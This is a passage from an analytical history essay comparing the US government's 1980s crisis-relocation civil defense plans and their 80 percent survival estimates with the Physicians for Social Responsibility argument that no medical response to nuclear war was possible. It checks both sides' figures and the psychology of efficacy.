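# Civil defense promises and the physicians' "no medical response" message in the 1980s nuclear debate

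## The dispute and the question it raises about efficacy

Civil defense is a government's effort to protect civilians from enemy attack and help them recover from it. In the United States of the early 1980s, it mainly meant preparing for nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Federal officials told citizens that they could survive such a war by leaving likely target cities in time and sheltering from fallout, the radioactive dust that settles after a nuclear explosion. Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), a national group of doctors, replied that no useful medical or individual response was possible and that only prevention mattered. Much of the dispute concerned blast, burns and hospital beds, but the underlying question was whether people who lose hope of protecting their families turn to politics or simply give up.

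By 1980 American civil defense had a long history but had accomplished little. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, describes the sirens, evacuation plans, school air-raid drills and survival films that Americans of the 1950s knew well. President John F. Kennedy urged a national shelter program on television in May 1961, and his administration then distributed thirty-five million copies of a hastily written booklet. Interest collapsed after 1963. According to *Our Missing Shield*, a sympathetic history of the program, fast-changing weapons, indifferent presidents and congresses, and thin budgets kept civil defense from ever ensuring substantial protection. The Carter administration established the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) by executive order on July 20, 1979, and FEMA took over civil defense, according to the Town of Newfields' *The History of Emergency Management*.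 Nuclear attack preparedness became FEMA's top priority under Ronald Reagan, according to *Emergency Planning*, a University of Arkansas Grantham course lecture. Its main plan was crisis relocation, moving people out of likely target areas during a crisis, before any attack.

A group of physicians founded PSR in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1961. They reasoned that since prevention is the only effective remedy for thermonuclear war, doctors should treat preventing war as a new area of preventive medicine, according to the historical note to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Physicians for Social Responsibility Records*. Membership declined after the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported, and by the early 1970s the group had more or less ceased to exist. Helen Caldicott, an Australian pediatrician working in Boston, revived it in 1978.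 Her standard speech described, street by street, what one warhead would do to the town she was speaking in. She later said in Drollette (2018), *A Conversation with Helen Caldicott*, that the medical framing was a very good way to teach people the danger and "to bring it home to their city."

The physicians who warned that no medical response to nuclear war was possible did not speak for the whole profession. According to *Medical profession and nuclear war*, a social history in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, most physicians stayed neutral, and professional organizations had helped with civil defense planning in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

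The political demand PSR's audiences were most likely to encounter was the nuclear freeze, a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Neither side would have to disarm first, and the idea could be explained to an ordinary voter in one sentence. By her own account, Caldicott helped lead the freeze movement while she was leading PSR. This overlap makes it hard to separate the doctors' message from the movement it may have caused.

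In 1961 Kennedy urged Americans to build shelters, and the first PSR formed. In May 1962 its members described the medical consequences of a thermonuclear attack in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the Cuban missile crisis followed in October. The Senate ratified the test ban treaty in September 1963, and public concern about nuclear weapons declined for about fifteen years. Caldicott revived PSR in 1978, FEMA began work in 1979, and Reagan took office in January 1981. The freeze campaign grew fastest in 1982. In November 1983 *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, reached a huge audience. By 1985 many freeze supporters had drifted away, but that year PSR shared in the Nobel Peace Prize as the American affiliate of an international federation of physicians against nuclear war.

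To explain why the quarrel broke out when it did, Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scared stiff* (1986), pointed to the Reagan administration's talk of fighting a nuclear war, a new generation of destabilizing weapons, the decline of détente, the studies of nuclear winter and the return of the peace movement itself. *Medical profession and nuclear war* adds a more specific trigger. Health professionals have usually become active when government policy raised the perceived risk of war, and the return of civil defense planning stirred up opposition among doctors. Boyer similarly argues that heavy official emphasis on civil defense fed nuclear fear in the 1950s. The government's reassurances could therefore frighten people, as the doctors' warnings did, because a plan to evacuate the cities implies that someone in Washington thinks evacuation may be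 necessary.

### Three beliefs about what one can do

Psychologists use the word efficacy for a person's belief that an action will work or that they can carry it out. The nuclear debate involved at least three such beliefs, and people arguing about it often shift from one to another.

Personal protective efficacy is the belief that one's own actions can keep oneself and one's family safe from a threat. A man has this belief if he stocks his basement with food and water and expects the supplies to get his family through the fallout. The survivalists of the period, who prepared privately to live through a catastrophe, held it strongly.

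Political efficacy is the belief that citizens, oneself included, can change what governments do through political action. For example, a woman who writes to her senator in favor of the freeze has it if she thinks her letter can make a difference. Fiske (1986) reviewed more than fifty studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* and found that the two main characteristics of antinuclear activists were a strong sense of political efficacy and how often they thought about nuclear war.

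Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can reach its goal. Members of a freeze committee have it if they think that together they can get a resolution through the town meeting. It usually accompanies political efficacy, and Fiske's description of activists, who believe that "citizens working together" can influence the government, combines the two. But someone who is sure that a million marchers would influence the White House may be equally sure that the march will go just as well without him. He stays home because he has collective efficacy but almost no political efficacy.

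The last case matters because the physicians were asking people to turn from shelters to a freeze campaign. A freeze campaign helps no one unless a great many people join, whereas a shelter, if it works at all, works even if the neighbors don't dig one.

### Protection motivation theory

Protection motivation theory is a widely used account of how people react to warnings. Rogers (1975) proposed it to explain fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by frightening them. In his account, the audience uses the message to appraise how bad the event would be, how probable it is, and how effective the recommended response would be. These appraisals, rather than fear itself, change attitudes. Rogers presented this as a special case of expectancy-value theories, in which the tendency to take an action depends on the value of its result and the chance that the action will produce it.

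Eight years later Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, added a fourth component, a person's confidence in being able to carry out the response. They gave 153 undergraduate smokers bogus essays that varied how likely smoking was to damage health, how serious the damage would be, how much quitting would help, and how able the reader was to quit. Students reported stronger intentions to stop when the essay made the harm more likely or quitting more effective. Confidence in being able to quit also had a direct effect, and it changed the effects of probability and effectiveness. The summary does not mention an effect of seriousness. That is a reason for caution in applying the theory to the physicians' lectures, which spent most of their time on seriousness, although deciding whether to smoke is very different from deciding what to do about missiles. Rogers's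 revised theory also includes the money, time or trouble that responding takes.

Suppose a householder values his family's survival in a nuclear war at 100 and gives a basement shelter an even chance of securing it. The shelter is worth 50 to him, less the cost of building it. If a doctor then convinces him that the chance is nil, the shelter is worth nothing. Further descriptions of burns and radiation sickness may make him value survival more, but a larger value multiplied by zero is still zero. The theory therefore predicts avoidance when a speaker heightens the sense of threat and offers no response. A person who cannot reduce the danger can still reduce his fear by not thinking about the danger, doubting the speaker or deciding that the matter is out of his hands.

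PSR offered a political response to replace the private one it had argued against. Suppose the householder values preventing the war at 200. If he thinks his own letter to Congress raises the chance of preventing it by one in a thousand, the letter is worth 0.2 to him. He may still write it, since a stamp is cheap, but he is unlikely to give up an evening a week. On this reasoning, the doctors' message should produce many signatures, letters and votes on a ballot question, but little action that takes more time and effort, unless it also raises people's estimate of what their own effort can do. The reasoning leaves out duty, anger and the company of other activists, all of which bring people to meetings.

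Some evidence suggests that PSR's own speakers ran into this difficulty. Jane Wales, the group's executive director, said in 1984 that the time for Caldicott-style speeches, which insiders called "bombing runs," was over. Sandman and Valenti report in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that she dated the change to an evening when someone in the audience interrupted to ask, "We know all that, but what can we do?" Fiske drew the same lesson from the research, that anyone who arouses fear must also offer an action that people believe is politically effective and within an ordinary person's power.

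### The redirection hypothesis and its rivals

The redirection hypothesis is that losing belief in personal protection moves people toward collective demands for prevention. Some officials had a similar idea well before the 1980s. Boyer quotes the minutes of a December 1959 Eisenhower cabinet meeting on the film *On the Beach*, in which the last people alive in Australia wait for the fallout. The civil defense director, Leo Hoegh, complained that the film produced "a feeling of utter hopelessness" and so undermined preparedness. Analysts at the State Department and the United States Information Agency instead feared that its emotional appeal for banning nuclear weapons might lead audiences to think of "radical solutions."

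For the hypothesis to hold, four things must have happened, each leading to the next.

1. The physicians' message lowered people's belief that they would survive a nuclear war.
2. That lower belief raised their demand for prevention.
3. The demand became action.
4. The action changed policy.

The argument that the physicians' lectures increased demand for arms control fails if any step fails, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. Americans certainly became less confident that they would survive a nuclear war. Fiske reports that the share rating their chances as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent in 1983. But that share rose steadily over decades, and PSR was small or defunct for most of them, so the lectures cannot account for most of the change. The link from survival beliefs to policy demands looks even weaker. A mutual freeze had 77 percent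 support, and Fiske adds that support for the idea had held firm since 1945. If survival beliefs were driving the demand for arms control, the demand should have grown as those beliefs collapsed. Perhaps it grew in intensity while the percentage stayed the same. A poll question that most people already answer yes to is poor at detecting such a change.

Most people took no action beyond telling a pollster that they favored the freeze. Writers have made their strongest and least supported claims about the effect on policy. *Global Environmental Change*, a paper on what clinicians might do about climate, asserts that physicians' groups played a major role in shifting the nuclear policy debate and public attitudes. Its evidence is the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize, but the prize committee honored the doctors for spreading information and creating awareness, which falls well short of changing what governments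 did.

Three accounts compete with redirection. One is fatalism, in which people persuaded that they cannot protect themselves conclude that nothing can be done at all. Powell, in a master's thesis on the doomsday models of the 1980s, finds commentators on both the left and the right who feared that such models would push Americans into despair. Sanford Gottlieb, who worked with an antinuclear campus group, warned in 1985 that courses on nuclear war were leaving students "feeling more impotent and depressed" than before. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had already given the name psychic numbing to shutting off feeling about a threat too terrible to face, and Sandman and Valenti thought frightening speeches made it worse. Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, traced inaction to the sense that individual action does not matter, rather than to numbing.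 They concluded that teaching people about the threat would achieve little unless it also built their sense of personal efficacy.

The message may also have had a negligible effect. Political scientists had long found that the media rarely change people's political attitudes. On this account, the arms buildup, the Reagan administration's rhetoric and the relocation plans frightened the public and drew audiences to PSR's lectures, but the lectures themselves did not change opinion. Boyer indirectly supports this view when he objects that psychic numbing, as a constant of human psychology, cannot explain why Americans swung between activism and apathy. Changes in government actions can explain these swings, at least in part.

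The remaining rival explanation is that the activists held these beliefs before any doctor spoke to them. Fiske found that antinuclear activists thought nuclear war preventable but not survivable, whereas survivalists thought it survivable but not preventable. Redirection would produce this pattern, but so would self-selection, if people who already believed in politics went to the lectures and people who already believed in shelters stayed away. Fiske's activists also tended to take part in other political causes and had a broad sense of control over their own lives, which makes it less likely that a speech about burns created their confidence. Sandman and Valenti made the same complaint about activists' testimonials to Caldicott's speech, which they said usually came from people who had never been numb.

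A survey taken at a single moment cannot distinguish between these last two explanations. It would help to measure the same people before and after they heard the message, recording their belief in survival, their political efficacy and their later political activity separately. Redirection requires belief in survival to fall and both political efficacy and activity to rise. If political efficacy falls along with belief in survival, fatalism is the better explanation. If neither changes, the activists either already held their convictions or got them from the news.

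## What civil defense planners promised

The redirection hypothesis holds only if people believed they could survive a nuclear war and then lost that belief. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, federal officials gave people reason to believe they could, saying that about four in five Americans would survive if the cities were evacuated before a Soviet attack. The estimate came from serious staff work, but it depended on a series of conditions, only some of which Washington controlled.

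### Why they chose evacuation

In the early 1950s planners could hope to empty a city after the alarm, because Soviet bombers would need hours to reach it. Missiles cut that time to minutes. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of Congress, explains that people would therefore have to leave during a political crisis, several days before any launch, because the government thought an attack likely.

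Sheltering people where they lived had become less promising. The survival supplies the government bought for public shelters in the early 1960s had passed their shelf life. Bardyl Tirana, who ran the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency before FEMA absorbed it, said that its $100 million a year was money "down a rathole" unless the country committed to a long-term program at least twice that size. According to *Our Missing Shield*, which FEMA commissioned, he estimated that blast shelters in the cities and fallout shelters elsewhere would cost about $60 billion, which he thought the country would not accept economically or politically.

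In 1977 Defense Department analysts compared how six civil defense programs would perform in a large Soviet attack in the mid-1980s. They estimated that perhaps 20 percent of the population would survive with no civil defense. The existing program might raise that to 30 percent, reasonably effective crisis relocation to over 80 percent, and a full system of blast shelters to about 90 percent. According to Kiser's *Crisis Relocation and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986), FEMA's director, John Macy, gave Congress the same four percentages in 1980. Relocation appeared to save almost as many people as blast shelters at about a thirtieth of the cost. Kiser, an army officer who favored a stronger program, put the cost of relocation at about $2 billion and of blast shelters at almost $60 billion.

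### Two presidents' directives

President Carter made relocation part of national policy in Presidential Directive 41 (PD-41), which he issued on September 29, 1978. He wanted a program that would improve Americans' chances of surviving a nuclear war, strengthen deterrence and make it harder for the Soviets to coerce the United States in a crisis. The program had to include plans for moving people out of danger during such a crisis, and it also had to be useful in natural disasters. The directive included no program details or budget. Tirana was still pleased, and called it the first time a president had given civil defense a role in strategic policy.

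Reagan added a survival target and a deadline to civil defense policy. His first directive, the White House's *US Civil Defense Policy* (1982), dated February 3, called for plans and equipment by the end of 1987 to "ensure the survival of at least 80 percent of the population." Three weeks later he replaced it with a second version of *US Civil Defense Policy* (1982), known as National Security Decision Directive 26 (NSDD-26), which made 80 percent an approximate goal and moved the deadline to the end of 1989. The second version also stated more plainly the conditions the figure depended on: the government would have strategic warning, meaning days of notice that an attack was coming; the population would already have dispersed; and the Soviets would aim mainly at military and industrial targets.

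FEMA put the cost of its program at $4.2 billion over seven years and asked for $252 million in the first, about double the previous year's budget, but Congress cut the request. The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group led by a retired rear admiral, opposed the program. Its *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982) puts the eventual cost at over $10 billion, because FEMA's total left out items such as blast shelters for workers. The paper also describes NSDD-26 as a sharp break with Carter's policy, which is only partly right. Both presidents kept offensive nuclear forces as the "preponderant" factor in deterrence, and both hoped to shape how others saw the strategic balance. Reagan added the survival target, the protection of industry and the aim of keeping the population alive "even in a protracted general war."

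### How crisis relocation would work

Evacuation would begin when American leaders saw tension rising sharply or Soviet cities emptying. It would take at least three days in some areas and at least a week in the largest cities. It also depended on what planners called the surge, a rush of training, shelter stocking and public instruction that people would not put up with in peacetime. The surge would have taken about a year under the existing program. The extra money would mainly shorten it to one or two weeks.

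About 150 million people would then leave some 400 risk areas. Sixty-three of these surrounded important military installations, and the other 330 or so were industrial and military sites and urban areas of 50,000 people or more. The evacuees would travel, mostly in their own cars, to about 2,000 host areas at least 50 miles away, an average of 75,000 newcomers for each. Most host areas were small rural towns. State governments, under federal contracts, were to assign each risk area's population to particular hosts, check the warning systems and arrange food. Planners accepted that they would have to work region by region in the crowded corridor from Washington to Boston.

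Earlier versions of the plan were smaller. In a 1977 review of relocation, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 134 million people in the 400 high-risk areas. A contractor's study the next year assumed that about 80 percent of them, or 110 million, would go. The auditors warned that host areas had barely enough shelter spaces for their own residents.

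Evacuees would then need shelter from fallout, and FEMA expected to identify about 1.5 million public and private buildings in the host areas that could provide it. Work crews with bulldozers, shovels and buckets would pile earth against the walls and on the roofs, then bring in food, water, medical supplies, air filters and radiation meters. Trained managers would run the larger shelters. Tens of millions of evacuees who did not fit in these buildings would build their own expedient shelters.

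All this required staff, and FEMA hoped to reach 7 to 8 million emergency workers in a crisis, many of them police, reservists and local officials. The OTA analysts estimated that 2.4 million people would need training just to measure radiation. The trucks that normally supplied the cities would have to supply the countryside instead.

Planners wanted about four million essential workers to live with their families in nearby host areas and commute into the evacuated cities in two shifts to keep key industries running. NSDD-26 called for studies of blast shelters at their workplaces. FEMA warned that without good blast protection many workers would probably stay with their families. Factory crews were also to grease their machines, wrap them in plastic or burlap and bury them as the crisis deepened. Boeing, which had tested the method by setting off TNT near buried equipment, estimated that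 much of American industry could protect itself this way in four to six days.

If no attack came, the government would have to decide when to send everyone home. The Carter administration's analysts doubted that either country could keep its people dispersed for more than about a month.

### What the citizen had to do

Civil defense planners promised the public almost nothing in peacetime. According to the Center for Defense Information, FEMA wanted only passive acceptance from the public until a crisis came, and newspapers would print the shelter instructions as an attack threatened. Householders would then load the car with tools, building materials, a radio with spare batteries, and at least two weeks of food, water, medicine and sanitary supplies. At a gallon per person per day, two weeks of water for a family of four would weigh about 470 pounds. The center's analysts doubted that a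 family could fit any significant share of its materials into its car.

On reaching the host area, the family would report to a shelter or start digging. FEMA had designs for shelters above ground, below ground and half-buried. Most needed a good supply of small trees or household doors, and three to five people working 6 to 18 hours each. Families would also have to improvise air pumps, lamps and stoves. The center calculated that 2,000 such shelters, enough for 10,000 people, could use 300,000 to 500,000 logs, or 150 to 250 per shelter.

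The best-known summary of this advice came from T. K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense who had earlier managed Boeing's tests of buried machinery. "Everybody's going to make it if there are enough shovels to go around," he said. He advised people to dig a hole, lay a couple of doors over it and throw three feet of dirt on top, because "it's the dirt that does it."

He had a point about the dirt. Fallout harms people mainly through gamma rays from dust on the ground and on roofs, and any heavy material absorbs them. Roughly every three and a half inches of packed earth cuts gamma radiation by half, so three feet halves the dose about ten times and lets through around a thousandth. Fallout also decays quickly. By a standard rule of thumb, the dose rate drops to a tenth for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. A rate of 1,000 rem an hour one hour after the explosion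 would fall to about 100 at seven hours, 10 at two days and 1 at two weeks. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and about 150 within a few days can threaten a healthy adult's life.

A person standing in the open at that spot for the two weeks would receive about 3,400 rem. Someone under Jones's three feet of earth would receive about 3.5. An ordinary basement that stopped nine-tenths of the radiation would still let in 340, so survival there would depend on the quality of the shelter. But a covered hole does little to protect anyone close to the explosion, and the word "everybody" contradicted the government's own estimates that tens of millions of people would die even if the plan worked.

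In *Protect and Survive*, a booklet that went on public sale in 1980, the British government told people to stay at home, on the grounds that nowhere in Britain was safe from both the weapons and the fallout. Householders were to choose a room far from the roof and outside walls, block its windows, and build an inner refuge by leaning doors against a wall and weighing them down with bags or boxes of earth or sand. They needed enough food and water for fourteen days. The booklet also covered what to do with the body if someone in the refuge died. American planners gave similar advice about fallout, earth shielding and preparing for two weeks, but they would have told a family in Birmingham, Alabama, to leave home.

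### Where 180 million survivors came from

The Center for Defense Information, an opponent of the program, reports that FEMA claimed 180 million people would survive and society would recover in "a relatively few years." Macy's testimony gave a similar figure, which suggests the Center did not exaggerate the claim. He estimated 44 million survivors with no program, 66 million with the current program, 175 million with relocation and 198 million with blast shelters, which implies a population of roughly 220 million. FEMA's 180 million is 80 percent of 225 million, close to the actual population in the early 1980s. Even if the plan succeeded, the remaining 45 million people would die, about a hundred times the number of Americans who died in the Second World War.

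By a rough calculation, the estimate left little room for error. Of 225 million Americans, 150 million lived in risk areas. The Carter administration's analysts assumed that 80 percent of them would get out, which would put 120 million evacuees in the countryside with the 75 million people already there and leave 30 million behind. If everyone who stayed behind died, only 15 million of the 195 million in the countryside, or one in thirteen, could die before the number of survivors fell below 180 million. Some of those left behind would survive, which would loosen the limit a little. But the people in the countryside would include families in unfinished shelters, people who ran out of water and people too ill to dig.

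The most useful official test of the 80 percent figure is a 1978 study by several agencies, done before PD-41. Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist then on the National Security Council staff, summarized it for Carter's national security adviser. His *PRC Meeting on Civil Defense* includes estimates of the immediate survivors of a major exchange in the mid-1980s. The right-hand column below applies his percentages to 225 million people.

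| Where Americans are when the missiles land | Immediate survivors | Out of 225 million |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuated, and the Soviets do not target the evacuees | 60–90% | 135–203 million |
| Evacuated, and the Soviets target them | 50–70% | 113–158 million |
| Still at home, and the Soviets do not target population | 35–65% | 79–146 million |
| Still at home, and the Soviets target population | 25–40% | 56–90 million |

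Eighty percent lies in the upper part of the most favorable range. Huntington thought the true figure was much closer to 90 percent than 60, and said that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the program's chief critic within the government, had insisted on the low figure. Even so, he used the midpoints in his own comparison, by which relocation would raise survival from 50 to 75 percent and save about 55 million people. Macy's testimony implied a gain of 109 million, nearly twice as many.

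Most of the difference lies in the starting point. Macy put survival under the current program at 30 percent, while Huntington's midpoint was 50. Macy's figure falls within the range for people who stay at home under an attack that deliberately targets them. If the Soviets also targeted the evacuees, 50 to 70 percent would survive after relocation, according to the same study. The Defense Department may have had other reasons for its figures, but assuming the harsher attack without evacuation and the milder one with it will make any evacuation plan look better than it is.

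Of their assumptions, planners had the least control over warning time. Without at least a week's notice, most people would still be at home, and the midpoint estimate of survivors would fall by about 56 million. The 1978 analysts calculated that an American attack midway through a Soviet evacuation would kill 30 million more people than an attack after it. They published no comparable figure for the United States in that summary, but the Center for Defense Information argued that an attack on Americans who were still on the road could kill more of them than if they had stayed home. A Soviet leader who intended to strike would therefore have strong reason to do so before an American evacuation was complete.

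The estimate also depended on a working organization, which barely existed. Tirana told a Senate committee in January 1979 that plans on paper alone, without communications, warning systems and exercises with local officials, would yield about 40 percent survival in a heavy attack, or 90 million people instead of 180 million. The OTA analysts wrote that the country had more than enough identified shelter spaces, a vast road network and a large urban exodus every holiday weekend, but that "no one at all thinks that the United States has an effective civil defense." Their objection was that some parts were in place and others missing, and people could not survive for two weeks in a shelter without water.

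According to the Center for Defense Information, FEMA assumed that the Soviets would launch a single, simultaneous attack and hit none of the 70 American nuclear power plants. A second wave a few days later would catch people who had come out for food. The 1978 analysts said they had not examined repeated attacks. They did calculate that detonating weapons on or near the ground, which throws more radioactive dust into the air, could kill another 15 million Soviet citizens through early fallout.

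The last large assumption is that people who survived the attack would go on living. The official percentages count immediate survivors. Critics complained that the study neglected everything after the first thirty days, and Huntington replied that any judgment about the world after that would be "90 percent conjecture." He may well have been right, but then the promise of recovery within a few years was conjecture too. The same analysts expected 70 to 90 percent of each country's targeted industry to be destroyed. If hunger, cold and disease killed one survivor in ten over the following year, the 180 million would become 162 million, or 72 percent. If they killed one in four, it would be 135 million, or 60 percent. Nobody knew which figure was closer, and the OTA analysts concluded that the incalculable effects of nuclear war matter at least as much as those people try to calculate.

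### The planners' defense

The plan had some value even though the 80 percent figure was fragile. The planners' strongest point was that blast and fire kill within a limited distance of each explosion, while fallout can drift over thousands of square miles where the buildings are still standing. Survival in that larger area would depend mostly on how much mass lay between people and the dust. Even the 60 percent survival figure that the arms control agency insisted on for an evacuated population is above the 50 percent midpoint for people who stayed at home.

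In *American Civil Defense 1945*, the FEMA planner Blanchard (1985) wrote that civil defense "can work" and that every government study of it published between 1945 and 1974 found that it could save tens of millions of lives. He thought the obstacles were social and political. He had a professional interest in concluding that civil defense could work, and many of the studies came from agencies whose budgets depended on that conclusion. Still, opponents inside the government argued only that the number saved by relocation would be minor next to the destruction and that the survivors would envy the dead. They did not show that relocation would save nobody. Huntington replied that whether the survivors would envy the dead was "something for the survivors, not us, to decide."

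Private enthusiasts pushed the argument further than the officials did. In *Don't Plan to Die* (1982), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, a former ecology student argued that an informed and prepared family could come close to a 100 percent chance of long-term survival. He accused Caldicott of frightening people out of preparations that might save them. Some of his corrections were sound, such as his point that making a bomb ten times more powerful only about doubles the radius of its damage. But he was wrong to say that such a bomb is only twice as dangerous, because doubling the radius quadruples the area and roughly quadruples the number of people inside it. He also thought the arsenals could kill about half the population of each warring country. Preparation would do little to help that half, and the physicians would point out that many of the survivors would be injured.

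The planners also had to answer the charge that preparing for nuclear war makes it more likely. Huntington told the Senate committee in 1979 that lifeboats do not tempt a captain to sail into worse weather. They may not save everyone and cannot save the ship, but nobody would want to cross an ocean without them. He thought a little over $200 million a year was a modest price for civil defense. Kiser adds that a Soviet attack might not be all-out, and that the fewer the weapons used, the larger the share of the country in which a fallout shelter would matter.

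The lifeboat comparison works if civil defense doesn't affect how leaders behave. But Huntington also told the senators that relocation would strengthen deterrence and give the president more options in a crisis, and both PD-41 and NSDD-26 justified civil defense partly by its effect on Soviet calculations. Such a program could also alarm Soviet leaders. Lifeboats are always in plain sight, but an evacuation of 150 million people would begin at the worst moment of a crisis, when each side was watching the other for signs of an attack. Some of the analysts in the 1978 study feared that civil defense would encourage leaders to take risks by giving them the illusion that they could limit the damage.

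The planners could fairly say that none of this had been shown to happen. The Soviet Union had a much larger civil defense program, and no one could point to a crisis in which it had made Soviet leaders more reckless. Opponents in the same study claimed that civil defense had never influenced a crisis decision in either direction, which weakens the fear of provocation as much as the hope of deterrence. There was too little evidence to settle the matter. Quiet planning, such as surveying buildings and printing instructions, probably carried little risk, while ordering people to evacuate the cities would probably have carried much more.

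### What the government advises now

During the 1980s, FEMA moved away from separate plans for nuclear war. It planned to use the same organization and equipment for floods, industrial accidents and attacks. Blanchard describes this approach as a response to critics who had called civil defense a strategy for fighting wars. Reagan confirmed the change in February 1987 in the White House directive *U.S. Civil Defense*, which supported preparation for all hazards as long as it also helped the country prepare for attack.

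Today's federal guidance for a nuclear explosion is to get inside, stay inside and stay tuned. FEMA advises people to go into the nearest solid building, preferably brick or concrete, and to move to the basement or the middle, away from the roof and outer walls. Those outside the zone of heavy damage may have ten minutes or more before fallout arrives. Anyone who was outdoors after it began to fall should take off their outer clothing and wash exposed skin. Everyone should stay inside for at least 24 hours unless the authorities say otherwise. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate from fallout a day after the explosion is about 2 percent of the rate at one hour.

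The advice relies on the same physics as Jones's three feet of dirt, but following it doesn't require a car, logs or a week of warning. Officials also don't predict what percentage of the country would survive by following it.

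## Why physicians said there was no medical response

The government's survival estimates counted everyone alive just after an attack, including people with deep burns, crushed limbs or radiation sickness. Physicians argued that almost nobody would treat these people, because an attack on the cities would kill the doctors and wreck the hospitals, so the only useful thing medicine could do about nuclear war was to help prevent it. Their calculation that care would fall hopelessly short in a full-scale war holds up even under much more favorable assumptions than they used. Some went further and said that nothing useful could be done at all, which is wrong for a single explosion.

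### From Boston to the "final epidemic"

In the early 1960s a group of Boston doctors held study sessions on nuclear war in the living room of Bernard Lown, a cardiologist who had become interested in the subject after hearing a speech by the peace activist Philip Noel-Baker. The group became the first PSR. *Chain Reactions* (Miller, 2018) describes the papers they published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on May 31, 1962, which worked through a Soviet attack on Boston. The scenario was a simplified version of an attack that a congressional subcommittee considered likely, with a 20-megaton bomb exploding at ground level in the city and an 8-megaton bomb at an air base about 20 miles away. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, about 75 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

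The larger bomb would destroy everything within four miles, including deep blast shelters and most of the area's hospitals. About two million of the region's roughly 3.5 million people would die at once, and another million would need medical care. Even people in shelters up to 15 miles away would probably die, because buildings would collapse on them or fires would use up their oxygen.

Lown, Victor Sidel and Jack Geiger wrote the paper on what doctors could do for the million injured. They expected patients to ask for euthanasia every day, and they thought the profession's codes of ethics "curiously and sadly obsolete" for answering these requests. They wrote that physicians "must also explore" prevention, which still left room for treating the wounded. In April 1982, the American College of Physicians went further in *The Medical Consequences of Radiation Accidents and Nuclear War*, calling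 prevention "the only reasonable medical response" to nuclear weapons.

Not all doctors had drawn that lesson in 1962, when medical organizations were still helping with civil defense. The college, a society of internists, dates the change of mind to around 1980, when weapons production was rising, arms control talks had failed and new weapons seemed more likely to provoke a war than to deter one. The casualty estimates had been in print for eighteen years by then, so they alone cannot have changed the doctors' minds.

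The medical literature then grew quickly. In 1980 Howard Hiatt, dean of the Harvard School of Public Health, published "Preventing the Last Epidemic" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and Geiger published "Addressing Apocalypse Now" in the *American Journal of Public Health*. That September, at a symposium in New York, Geiger described the medical problems an attack on the city would cause. The same year Lown, the radiologist Herbert Abrams and two other American doctors joined Soviet colleagues to found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which had 145,000 members in forty countries within five years. IPPNW's *1981 Airlie House Congress Declaration* gives reasons physicians in particular should work to prevent nuclear war, including their special knowledge of the medical problems and their ability to work with colleagues across borders.

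"The final epidemic" became the campaign's best-known phrase. Helen Caldicott used it as the title of a 1982 article, and Hiatt used it again in 1984. The metaphor gave doctors a reason to speak, since epidemics are a medical matter, and it made prevention sound like ordinary medical sense, because public health officers stop epidemics with clean water and vaccines long before they could treat every patient. But it also hides some of the difficulty, because the Soviet Union, unlike a microbe, would watch what the United States did and adjust its plans. Supporters of civil defense also stressed that a doctor who wants to prevent an epidemic doesn't usually advise people against protecting themselves from it.

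In Britain the campaign reached the medical establishment in March 1983, three years after *Protect and Survive* went on sale, when the British Medical Association's board of science and education published a report on nuclear war. *Doctors and the bomb* (1983), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, welcomed the report as the final confirmation of a scientific consensus. Medical services would have "no hope of coping," and survivors could not expect any treatment for their burns, injuries, infections or radiation sickness. In the United States the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academy of Sciences, held a symposium in September 1985 and published the papers the next year, including the most detailed version of the casualty calculations.

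### Why treatment would fail

The physicians' argument starts with the number of injured people. In *Medical Supply and Demand in a Post-Nuclear-War World*, Abrams (1986) used a scenario FEMA itself had designed for planning, in which the Soviets explode 6,559 megatons on American military bases, industry and cities of more than 50,000 people. FEMA's figures imply that 93 million Americans would survive, 32 million of them injured. About 23 million would have some degree of radiation sickness and 14 million would have burns, wounds or both, with many people in both groups. Five million of the wounded would need surgery within a few days, nearly a quarter of the roughly 21 million operations American surgeons performed in all of 1978.

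The attack would kill or disable most doctors. In 1981 about 73 percent of Americans lived in or near the larger cities, but 87 percent of doctors and 76 percent of hospital beds were there. Abrams assumed that the attack would kill or disable all the city doctors and destroy all the city hospitals. That would leave 48,000 of the 371,000 active physicians, or one for every 663 injured people. A doctor who worked twelve hours a day and gave each patient half an hour would need four weeks to see them all once. Some 17.6 million people would need a hospital bed, or 64 people for each bed left.

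Hiroshima gives some support to the assumption about doctors and nurses. The American College of Physicians notes that the bomb killed 65 of the city's 150 physicians outright and wounded most of the others, and that 1,654 of its 1,780 nurses were dead or too badly hurt to work. Still, some doctors in American cities would survive. In 1981 Abrams had put the number of surviving doctors higher, at just under 80,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Doctor Who Prescribes World Nuclear Antidotes*. Brody (1982), in *The Family Physician and Nuclear War*, assumed that a fifth of doctors would survive, with nearly 200 acutely injured people each. If half of the city doctors were unhurt, a more generous assumption than either of these, about 210,000 doctors would have some 150 patients each, and spending half an hour on each patient would take more than six days.

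A more serious weakness is that Abrams seems to have assumed people were still at home, so the calculation doesn't test the government's plan to relocate them. The 93 million survivors are about half of the 180 million FEMA promised, and close to the 1978 interagency range for a population still in the cities when the Soviets targeted them. If crisis relocation had worked, most of the doctors would have left too.

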